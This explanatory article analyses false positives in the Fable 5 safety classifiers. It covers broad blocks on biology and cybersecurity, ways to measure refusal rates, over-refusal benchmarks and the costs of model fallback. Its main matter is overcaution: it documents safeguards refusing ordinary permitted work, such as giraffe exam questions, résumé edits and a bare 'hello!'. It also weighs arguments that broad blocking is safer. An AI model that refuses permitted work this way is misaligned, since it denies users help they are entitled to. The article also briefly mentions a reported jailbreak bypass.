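But a wide margin also creates more blocks for people to bypass. Someone who gets Fable 5 to do a harmless task that the classifier normally blocks has technically jailbroken it. To an outsider, this may look like a serious failure, even if the answer is useless to an attacker.

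### The June bypass and the July classifier

Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June was of this kind. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small and relatively weak Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code from the report.

If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, so missing those requests did little extra harm. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses similar reasoning. Its example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would get the lowest rating now that every scanner detects it.

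Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it ran these comparisons while trying to get its models back online. The comparisons also cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same technique might have been more useful on harder code, where Fable 5 has a larger advantage over other models, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models.

Anthropic trained the stricter July classifier anyway. The company expects the few answers that get past the 99% block to lack the detail an attacker would need. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so outsiders can't weigh those extra flags against the benefit. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

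The new block may not prevent much, because Fable 5 sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened, the user could get much the same help from it.

The main benefit was probably that Fable 5 could return. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes the new limits as a response to US government concerns. If a government can take a model offline over a harmless miss, the developer has to include the shutdown in C_miss, which gives it a reason to block requests that pose almost no danger.

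In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris argues that all US developers now face this pressure. She points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign or open-weight models. She compares the situation to the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption, which made data easier to steal.

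Willison (2026) quotes a related argument that Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability behind them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A classifier leaves the ability in place, but if it can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's, it has to block both or allow both.

These objections are strongest where other models offer the same help, because a block then slows defenders without stopping attackers. They are weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as finding very complex vulnerabilities, because a blocked attacker can't simply switch to another model.

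### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this task, but it outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

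Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives because misuse, as it later put it, "could potentially be catastrophic". A very high C_miss can justify blocking a virologist whose work is probably legitimate, but it is a poor reason to block someone asking about a blood test, since even a perfect answer would not help anyone make a weapon. The launch classifier blocked such questions largely because it was imprecise. Anthropic says in its *System Card* that it put robustness and coverage first so it could launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards. The August update removed many of these blocks.

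Classifiers can't remove all the risk, however low the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Lowering the threshold would block more student questions without preventing that.

### Was this better than waiting?

Mowshowitz argues for the early launch in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The practical alternative to a Fable that falls back to Opus 5% of the time was to use Opus 100% of the time, and anyone who disliked Fable could still do that. Users naturally compare the 5% version with one that falls back 1% of the time, which didn't exist yet.

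Suppose a more precise classifier takes eight weeks to build. If Fable launches without waiting for it, a typical programmer can use Fable for most of their work during those weeks. A biologist has to use Opus for biology whether or not the launch is delayed. No user is worse off than with a delay, as long as the early launch doesn't slow down work on the better classifier.

That condition seems to have held. Anthropic expected a delay to take "weeks or months", and the narrower biology classifier arrived about two months after launch. Real traffic may have helped, since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days partly to find false positives. After the update, Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Waiting to release the model until it could serve professional biologists would have delayed access for everyone else.

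Launching early still exposes the public to some risk that withholding the model would avoid. In the example of a million requests, the classifier misses five harmful ones. The argument for launching early therefore depends on the classifiers catching nearly all dangerous requests, which is also why they are so broad.

Moussouris and Mowshowitz reach different conclusions partly because Mowshowitz compares Fable 5 with having no Fable, while Moussouris compares it with a Fable that blocks less. Elkan warns that losses make sense only when measured from the same baseline. Moussouris and Mowshowitz can both be right, and the main question is whether a narrower classifier that was safe enough already existed.

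Anthropic says it didn't have a narrower classifier for biology in June. In July, it already had one for cybersecurity, which Fable 5 had launched with and CAISI's testers had reportedly found extraordinarily strong. The case for launching early supports the June blocks, but not the extra ones added in July. The best defence of the extra blocks is that the government might otherwise have kept Fable 5 offline.

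Broad blocks also become harder to justify the longer they last, especially for researchers. Safety may justify a delay of a few weeks, but an indefinite one is much harder to defend. Anthropic reports that its protein design experts sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that 9 of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates. If outside researchers could do the same, they would lose a great deal by falling back to Opus.

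Trusted access can let more harmless requests through without raising the threshold. Anthropic notes that legitimate and harmful high-risk cyber work differ mainly in who is doing it and with what authorisation, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text. Vetting users provides that information. If a developer knows that a request comes from an established vaccine laboratory, the probability of harm is much lower, and the same rule may allow a request it would block from a stranger. Small companies and independent researchers who can't pass the vetting are still subject to the broad block.

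## Measuring the false-positive rate

Whether a broad block is justified depends partly on how many harmless requests it stops. To measure this, a tester has to decide what counts as a false positive, choose a unit, find the mistakes and check enough requests. Testers who make these choices differently can honestly report figures for the same classifier that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Deciding what counts

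In its August post on biology, Anthropic uses "false positive" both for blocks on out-of-scope content and for blocks on very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. In its July list of cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic does not distinguish the two senses, and describes any blocks on benign work such as debugging as "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin".

Neither sense covers legitimate professional work that the rules are meant to block, such as penetration testing. A third definition would include it.

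Suppose 10,000 harmless security requests reach a classifier, with these invented results:

| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Benign use, such as debugging | 9,000 | 90 |
| Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems | 800 | 400 |
| High-risk dual use by authorised professionals | 200 | 190 |

The same classifier decisions give different false-positive rates depending on which uses count. If only benign use counts, the rate is 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Adding low-risk dual use makes it 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Adding the professionals as well makes it 680 out of 10,000, or 6.8%.

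Engineers who train the classifier can use the narrow rate to track how often it departs from its rules. But a developer can lower that rate by changing the rules. If the company in this example changed its rules to block scans of public systems, those 400 blocks would no longer count as mistakes and the rate would fall from 5% to 1%, but the classifier would still block users just as often. Prospective buyers should therefore ask for the broad rate, or at least for the rules behind the narrow one.

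### Choosing the unit

A false-positive rate can be a share of requests, sessions, tasks or users. Suppose 20 people each have five sessions of ten requests, all harmless, and the classifier blocks ten of the 1,000 requests. The blocks might hit ten different people once each, or all hit one person in one session.

| Share with at least one block | Ten people, one block each | One person, ten blocks |
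|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1% | 1% |
| Sessions | 10% | 1% |
| Users | 50% | 5% |

Converting a per-session rate into a per-request rate requires knowing how blocks cluster within sessions. The launch figure for Fable 5 was a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the rate is 5% and each session has 20 requests. If blocks are independent across requests, about 0.26% of requests are blocked. If every request in an affected session is blocked, the rate is 5% of requests. The real figure is probably somewhere between, since a person who asks one biology question often asks another.

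For people who use AI agents, the false-positive rate is often most useful when measured per task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline stops the whole pipeline. A per-request rate would count that refusal as one block among perhaps hundreds of successful steps.

A tester can also calculate the rate separately for each field, since it may differ greatly between them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for a system that blocked only information about chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a general sample of conversations. On 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the general figure.

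The false-positive rate varied widely even within chemistry. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. This means that the most advanced users were the most likely to be blocked by mistake. The researchers suggest that the classifiers aren't capable enough at chemistry to tell harmless questions from harmful ones at that level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching as many attacks, which supports that explanation.

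### Finding the false positives

The easiest method is to count how often the classifier flags live traffic. This flag rate includes correct blocks, so it is an upper bound on the share of traffic blocked by mistake. When harmful requests are very rare, most blocks are mistakes and the flag rate is close to that share. *Constitutional Classifiers* relies on this when it describes one system's refusal rate, about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, as its false-positive rate.

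This shortcut works less well for Fable 5, because its rules deliberately cover a lot of professional biology and security work. Whether those blocks are mistakes depends on the definition of a false positive. The flag rate also depends on how people react to being blocked. Someone who sends the same blocked question three times adds three flags. If enough biologists give up on Fable 5, the flag rate falls even though the classifier is no better.

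In a shadow deployment, like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, the classifier flags requests but doesn't block them, which avoids these reactions. However, people using an existing model may ask different questions than the people who will use a new, more capable one. A shadow deployment also still gives only a flag rate, so somebody has to review the flagged requests to learn how many were harmless.

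Experts can review a random sample of flagged requests to estimate what share are harmless. If the classifier flags 0.5% of requests, and reviewers judge 360 out of a random 400 flags to be harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.5% × 90%, or 0.45%. (Strictly, the result should be divided by the harmless share of all traffic, but that is close to 100%.) Sampling only flagged requests uses the reviewers' time efficiently, since 400 requests drawn at random from all traffic would include only about two flagged ones.

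Reviewers, like the classifier, usually can't tell whether someone asking for help breaking into a server has the owner's permission, so two careful reviewers might label the same request differently.

Developers increasingly use AI models as reviewers, which makes the rate depend on the reviewing model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own responses. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. A false positive here is presumably a conversation that Claude flagged and the stronger classifier did not, so if both mistook virology homework for weapons research, the flag would count as correct. The 1% also doesn't measure how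 often Claude refuses users, because Claude makes the assessment after it has responded.

Testers outside the company can't see its traffic, but they can send the model prompts that they already know to be harmless. Every block is then a false positive. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June 2026, the tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects:

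| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the software did not cause the blocks. The blocks came back as usage-policy errors, so they were easy to count without judging whether an answer was a refusal.

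The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry and medicine (72%) and none of the other 60. The rate would have been 100% with only biology questions and zero with only mathematics, so the figures for each subject are much more informative than the total. These are also exam questions, and real users may word theirs differently.

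User complaints are the quickest way to find out that something is wrong with a classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model shortly after launch, though it soon stopped doing so. This one example is enough to show that the classifier was blocking trivial questions. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. But complaints can't be turned into a false-positive rate, because people don't post about the hundreds of questions that worked.

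### How many prompts are enough

If a classifier blocks none of 500 harmless prompts in a test, its false-positive rate may still be above zero. A classifier that blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless requests would probably pass the same test.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

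(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier flags none of n harmless prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no false positives in 500 prompts, the upper limit is about 3/500, or 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the tester needs about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 prompts without a false positive.

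If some false positives do turn up, the tester needs more prompts to support the same claim:

| False positives found | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | about 9,500 |
| 2 | about 12,600 |
| 3 | about 15,500 |

It is sensible to plan for more than 6,000 prompts from the start, because a test with 6,000 has a 45% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the true rate is only 0.01%.

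In the small MMLU test, blocking all 15 high-school biology questions is strong evidence of a very high false-positive rate, since a classifier that blocked fewer than about 82% of such questions would be unlikely to block all 15. Blocking none of the 15 computer security questions is much weaker evidence of a low rate, because it is compatible with a rate of up to 18%. The tester also notes that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so a larger sample is needed to test this difference.

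These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests of interest. A tester learns little more from a thousand rewordings of 20 questions than from the 20 questions themselves. Repeating a prompt has the same limitation. Weidener and colleagues sent each of 141 prompts to each model five times, which produced 705 responses per model but from only 141 different prompts.

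After allowing for this, they found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 15 to 30 when they grouped the responses by prompt, and from about 6 to 78 when they grouped them by model. The second interval is wider because the study had 19 models, only four of them from Anthropic. Both intervals support the conclusion that Anthropic's models refused more, but the second leaves a lot of doubt about how much more.

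### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has published several rates for its classifiers, and they differ in almost every respect:

| Figure | System | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 44% | Prototype for red-teaming, 2025 | Refused share of Claude.ai traffic | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| About 1.74% | Improved version of the prototype | Refused share of Claude.ai traffic | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
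| 0.38 points | Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | Increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| 0.05% | Weapons classifiers for Sonnet 4.5 | Flagged share of queries, with nothing blocked | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Under 5% | Fable 5 at launch | Sessions with at least one fallback | Anthropic |
| 0.01% and 0.49% | Fable 5 at launch | Harmless test prompts refused, on the API and claude.ai | Anthropic |

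None of these is the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks in ordinary use.

The prototype's rate was as high as 44% because the researchers were testing whether anyone could break a very strict system, and nobody had to use it for work. The 0.38-point increase comes from a narrower system with a more carefully set threshold. It corresponds to 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The sample came from Free and Pro users and excluded companies using the API.

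Cunningham and colleagues present their 0.05% as a large improvement on 0.38%, an almost eightfold reduction, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The older figure is an increase per conversation, the newer one is a rate per query, and the two systems covered different weapons. The researchers also built their own version of the older design and measured it on production traffic, where it refused 0.073% of queries. The new system refused only about a third fewer. Their earlier two-stage design refused fewer still, at 0.036%. The new system's clearest advantages are therefore its much lower computing requirements and its resistance to attack.

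The developer also partly chooses the refusal rate by setting the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations before comparing how well they resisted attacks. A refusal rate therefore means little without the share of attacks caught at the same threshold.

The 0.05% rate doesn't apply to Fable 5, because its classifiers are much broader. The 2025 classifiers blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions, while Fable 5's classifiers at launch blocked 9 of the 15 college chemistry questions in the unsigned test.

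The figure of 5% of sessions comes from Fable 5, but Anthropic published it on launch day, using what it called early data. The sessions must therefore date from before most of the public had access, and those early users may not have been typical. Anthropic then changed the cybersecurity classifier in July and the biology classifier in August, so users in September could have had a quite different experience.

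The two figures from the *System Card* provide very little information about the new classifiers, although they look like the best evidence on false positives because Anthropic knew the prompts were harmless and Fable 5's classifiers were running during the test.

One problem is that most of the prompts probably didn't trigger Fable 5's new classifiers, which mainly target biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The prompts cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, including violence, in seven languages. Anthropic ran the same prompts on Mythos 5 with no deployment safeguards, and it refused 0.03% of them, compared with 0.01% for Fable 5, so adding the classifiers made no visible difference. If the set had contained many ordinary biology questions, the launch classifier should have flagged a lot of them.

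Those blocks might not have appeared in the results anyway. Anthropic defines over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts "the model declined to engage with", and it ran the test with model switching active. If a classifier blocked a question about cell division and Opus 4.8 answered it, the question may have counted as answered. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treated such cases. A false-positive rate ought to count them, because the user pays for Fable 5 and gets Opus 4.8.

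The gap between 0.01% and 0.49% probably has little to do with the classifiers either. On claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. One of Fable 5's instructions is not to state specific doses of illegal drugs, even to someone who says they want to reduce the harm. Opus 4.8 had the same 0.49% rate on claude.ai. The most likely explanation is that the instructions made both models decline more often.

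### Public over-refusal tests

Researchers outside the AI companies have built their own sets of harmless prompts, called over-refusal tests. The first was XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories. Its prompts are obviously safe but contain words that often appear in unsafe ones, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

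Tests such as OR-Bench deliberately collect prompts that are likely to confuse a safeguard, so a model that refuses 5% of OR-Bench will refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. When Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds for the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, they allowed refusals to rise by up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, but by only 0.5 points on ordinary WildChat conversations with several turns. Because Anthropic tuned the classifiers to stay within a limit on OR-Bench, it is a poor independent test of them.

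Another weakness of tests that contain only harmless prompts is that a model with no safeguards gets a perfect score. Newer tests therefore also include harmful or risky prompts. *BioTIER* (2026), a test for biology, scores both kinds of error and builds on two more general tests. FORTRESS pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts on subjects such as weapons and political violence. FalseReject covers 44 safety categories and also supplies training examples. Training on these examples reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

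RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, extends the pairing to 47 sets of three protein-design requests that are almost identical except for the target. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. If a model answers the first request and refuses the third, the likely reason is the biological risk of the target.

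In May 2026, a month before Fable 5 came out, the 19 models in the study refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these prompts. The researchers argue that this raw refusal rate ranks models badly, and they also calculate Youden's J:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is 0 for a model that refuses either everything or nothing, and a perfect score is 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better than them at detecting dual-use requests.

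However, J treats refusing the dual-use prompts as a success. A protein that binds to a toxin could be an antidote, and a laboratory developing one would see the refusal as a false positive. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software and found that refusal rates varied widely between companies. It interpreted this as a lack of consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. It concluded that a benchmark can't prescribe one correct pattern of refusals, because a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should have different standards.

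The same study found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. Models could refuse a task because it contained suspicious keywords but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. A classifier that relies on keywords will do badly on a test full of alarming words and may do much better on one written in neutral language, so the measured false-positive rate depends heavily on how the prompts are worded.

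Most tests also classify each response as either an answer or a refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that this misses a common kind of response, in which the model hedges but still gives some help. Nine of 18 frontier models did this on dual-use prompts. They also tried four alternative system prompts on a smaller set of questions. Refusal rates across these prompts varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the others.

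The stability of Anthropic's results suggests that something outside the model was doing much of the refusing. A classifier that checks for dangerous biology would probably be little affected by whether the system prompt calls the model a helpful research assistant. The refusal codes also support this explanation, since 99.8% of the strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. Testers who record these codes can separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. They should also record which model wrote each answer, in case a request fell back to another model.

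There is less public evidence on cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers blocked none of 15 computer-security questions, as expected, because Anthropic classes education and general discussion of security as benign. Exam questions don't involve the coding and debugging in which developers complain of blocks, or the long tasks that Anthropic emphasised in training these classifiers. To measure false positives in this field, a tester would need to give the model whole programming jobs, such as repairing a web server over several hours, and count how many it could finish without a block.

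## Working out what a small average rate means for a particular user

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That same week, some users got the weaker model almost every time they opened the program. Both can be true because the average doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users.

### Blocks concentrate in certain fields

In this invented example, 1,000 people each have ten sessions with a model. Forty of them work in a field that the classifiers cover broadly, and the other 960 do not.

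| Group | Users | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Fallback rate per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered field | 40 | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 9,600 | 48 | 0.5% |
| All users | 1,000 | 10,000 | 428 | 4.3% |

The average of 4.3% would fit Anthropic's launch figure, but nobody in the table has that rate. Most people see a fallback about once in 200 sessions, while the other 4% see one in 19 of every 20 sessions. If those 40 people lose patience and stop after two sessions each, the average drops to 1.3%, even though the classifiers are as strict as before.

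The average limits how many users can have a fallback in every session. If everyone has the same number of sessions and 5% of sessions involve a fallback, at most 5% of users can be affected this way. The limit is looser in practice because people who rarely use the model contribute few sessions to the average.

The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is the best public measurement of how concentrated blocks are in particular subjects. Fable 5 blocked 72% of the exam questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, including one on how long muscles take to rebuild their phosphocreatine after hard exercise, and none in the other subjects. A sports science student would therefore have had a very different experience of Fable 5 from an economics student.

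Anthropic's guidance also differs by field. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates. It does not recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development.

The safeguard on frontier AI development has an even more concentrated effect. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, The Register). If those organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share is likely to be lower, but it could still be many times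 0.03%.

Users' complaints come largely from biology and security, as one would expect. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) mentions a botanist whose photosynthesis calculations triggered a block. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Claburn also lists a bug report from someone who wanted help editing a résumé for a job in application security.

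The résumé is a useful example because the task has nothing to do with attacking computers. If the report is accurate, the profession's vocabulary was enough to trigger the classifier. But short complaints like these rarely include the full conversation, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the quoted word or something else in the session caused the block.

There is less evidence about AI safety researchers. They often write prompts about hacking or deception to test models, so they probably trigger the classifiers often. The closest documented case comes from a developer's post on exe.dev about asking Fable to prototype a benchmark for language models. Fable was making progress when a classifier stopped it and listed the category as "cyber". This is one person's experience, and the post doesn't establish what in the project caused the block.

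Improvements can also be concentrated among certain users. The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. If 85 of every 100 such fallbacks had come from people asking about symptoms or homework and 15 from virologists, an update could achieve the full 85% reduction by removing only the first group's fallbacks, and the virologists would have as many as before.

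### Long tasks give the classifiers more chances to intervene

When a person asks a chatbot one question, the classifiers check one request. An AI agent on a programming job sends a new request each time it reads a file, runs a test or edits some code, and the classifiers check every request.

Suppose each check has a probability p of producing a flag and the checks are independent. A single check passes with probability 1 − p, and all n checks in a session pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

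1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% and the session has 300 checks, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The table shows the chance for other values.

| Chance of a flag per check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | nearly 100% |

A rate that hardly anyone would notice in a short chat can interrupt a quarter of long jobs. To interrupt no more than 5% of jobs with 300 checks, the classifiers would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 5,800 checks.

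Users also have the most to lose on long jobs. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

The calculation wrongly assumes that flags are independent. Consecutive requests in a session usually concern the same project and contain much of the same text. If the first 100 pass, the next 200 probably will too, and if one is flagged, the next is much more likely to be flagged.

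A test from June shows how strong this correlation can be. HFT University's *Claude Fable 5 Calls "Fill This Buffer Fast" a Cyber Attack* (2026) compared four models on five small C++ tasks of the kind trading firms need. Each task had a plain version and one with an added sentence asking for the fastest possible code, and each model attempted each version eight times. One task was to write a function that fills a buffer, a block of memory supplied by another part of the program. Fable 5 refused the fast version of this task all eight times, under the category "cyber", and completed its other 72 attempts, including those at the plain version.

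Fable 5 refused 8 of 80 attempts, or 10%, but all eight refusals were on the same prompt, and no prompt had a rate near 10%. If the refusals had fallen at random among the attempts, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 3 billion. The refused prompt involved writing past the end of a buffer, a well-known way to break into software, which may be why the classifier objected. A developer who writes this sort of code every day could be blocked every day, while a colleague who works on web pages might never be blocked.

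To see how correlation changes the result, keep the average at 0.1% per check but divide the sessions into two kinds. Nine in ten involve routine code, with a rate of 0.02% per check, and the tenth involves a sensitive codebase, with a rate of 0.82%. For sessions with 300 checks:

| Kind of session | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| Routine code | 6% |
| Sensitive codebase | 92% |
| All sessions | 14% |

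The overall figure is 14% rather than 26%, because many of the flags now fall in sessions that other flags have already interrupted. When rates vary between sessions like this, using the average rate in the formula overstates the total number of interrupted sessions. It also badly understates the risk for anyone who works on the sensitive codebase. Users who can find the rate for their own kind of work will get a better estimate by using that instead.

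Developers described this sort of divide after Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that the classifier seemed to most affect people doing low-level programming in C, C++ and Rust, or working with Windows' Win32 interface. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a file or prompt reportedly triggered blocks or fallbacks, though both are ordinary programming terms. In Rust, for example, "unsafe" is a keyword that marks code where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks, so it can appear throughout a legitimate project.

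These accounts come mostly from Reddit posts and contain no counts. They fit Anthropic's warning about the new classifier, but nobody seems to have published a test comparing Rust or C++ with other languages on similar tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### One trigger can affect every session

Sometimes the trigger is in text that accompanies every request. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported such a case on 9 June. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier moved him to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!".

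Claburn quotes the bug report, which Famulare filed as issue 66657 in Claude Code's public tracker. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by hyrax.dev, which sells code-review software, adds that the classifier fired in six consecutive sessions. It also reports Famulare's conclusion that the classifier was reacting to the preamble Claude Code sends with every request, rather than to anything he had typed. The preamble contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the names of connected data sources, one of which was "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections" in Famulare's case.

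The "hello!" session is good evidence for this, because Famulare says it contained no files or tool results that could have set off the classifier, but the session doesn't show which part of the preamble was responsible. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* describes a separate bug report, issue 66587, in which a developer typed "hi" and got a fallback, and says several other users reproduced the problem. They probably didn't all have epidemiology databases connected, so there may have been more than one cause.

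For someone in Famulare's position, p is close to 100% at the first check. Keeping sessions short or rewording the question doesn't help.

Saved memory and connected services could have the same effect, since Fable 5's checks also cover them, according to Anthropic's help page. If a vaccine researcher's saved memory describes their work, that description could in principle trigger a fallback when they ask for help with a travel budget.

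A flag can also affect later requests. After a fallback from Fable to Opus, Anthropic's apps stay on Opus. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a similar arrangement for programs that use the API, in which later turns can go directly to Opus after one fallback.

Moving the rest of a session to the weaker model after the first flag greatly increases the share of requests that model answers. In the session with 300 checks and an independent 0.1% chance of a flag at each, Opus would answer 0.1% of requests if it handled only the flagged ones. If it also handles everything after the first flag, Fable answers request k only when none of the first k checks produces a flag, which has a probability of 0.999ᵏ. This averages about 86% over the 300 requests, so Opus answers the other 14%.

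When several agents work on a job together, only the flagged agent switches to Opus. Bricken and colleagues explain that the others stay on Fable 5, so one project may contain work from both models. If the developer hasn't set up a fallback for the flagged agent, it gets a refusal instead, and an error in one agent can stop the whole job.

### How much a fallback costs the user

Anthropic argues that users who hit a block still get help from a strong model. Opus 4.8 was the company's best generally available model until Fable 5 came out, and it answered all 120 questions in the June test. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. That difference may not matter for many everyday questions. For example, a student who asks about natural selection loses very little if Opus answers correctly.

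The fallback has also improved in biology, where blocked requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

Opus, the fallback model, is a worse substitute for Fable on the long, difficult jobs that people pay Fable to do. The fallback may also not happen. Bricken and colleagues warn that API customers must request it in every call, and that retry buttons and similar features often send their own requests without it. A user of such a program may get a good answer from Opus on the first attempt and a refusal after pressing "retry".

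The volume of complaints is also a poor guide to the share of users who have a problem. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If 1% of them had serious trouble, that would be 180,000 to 300,000 people, enough to fill a bug tracker and several Reddit threads. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, wrote that Fable 5 beat nearly every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin", and did not dwell on the restrictions.

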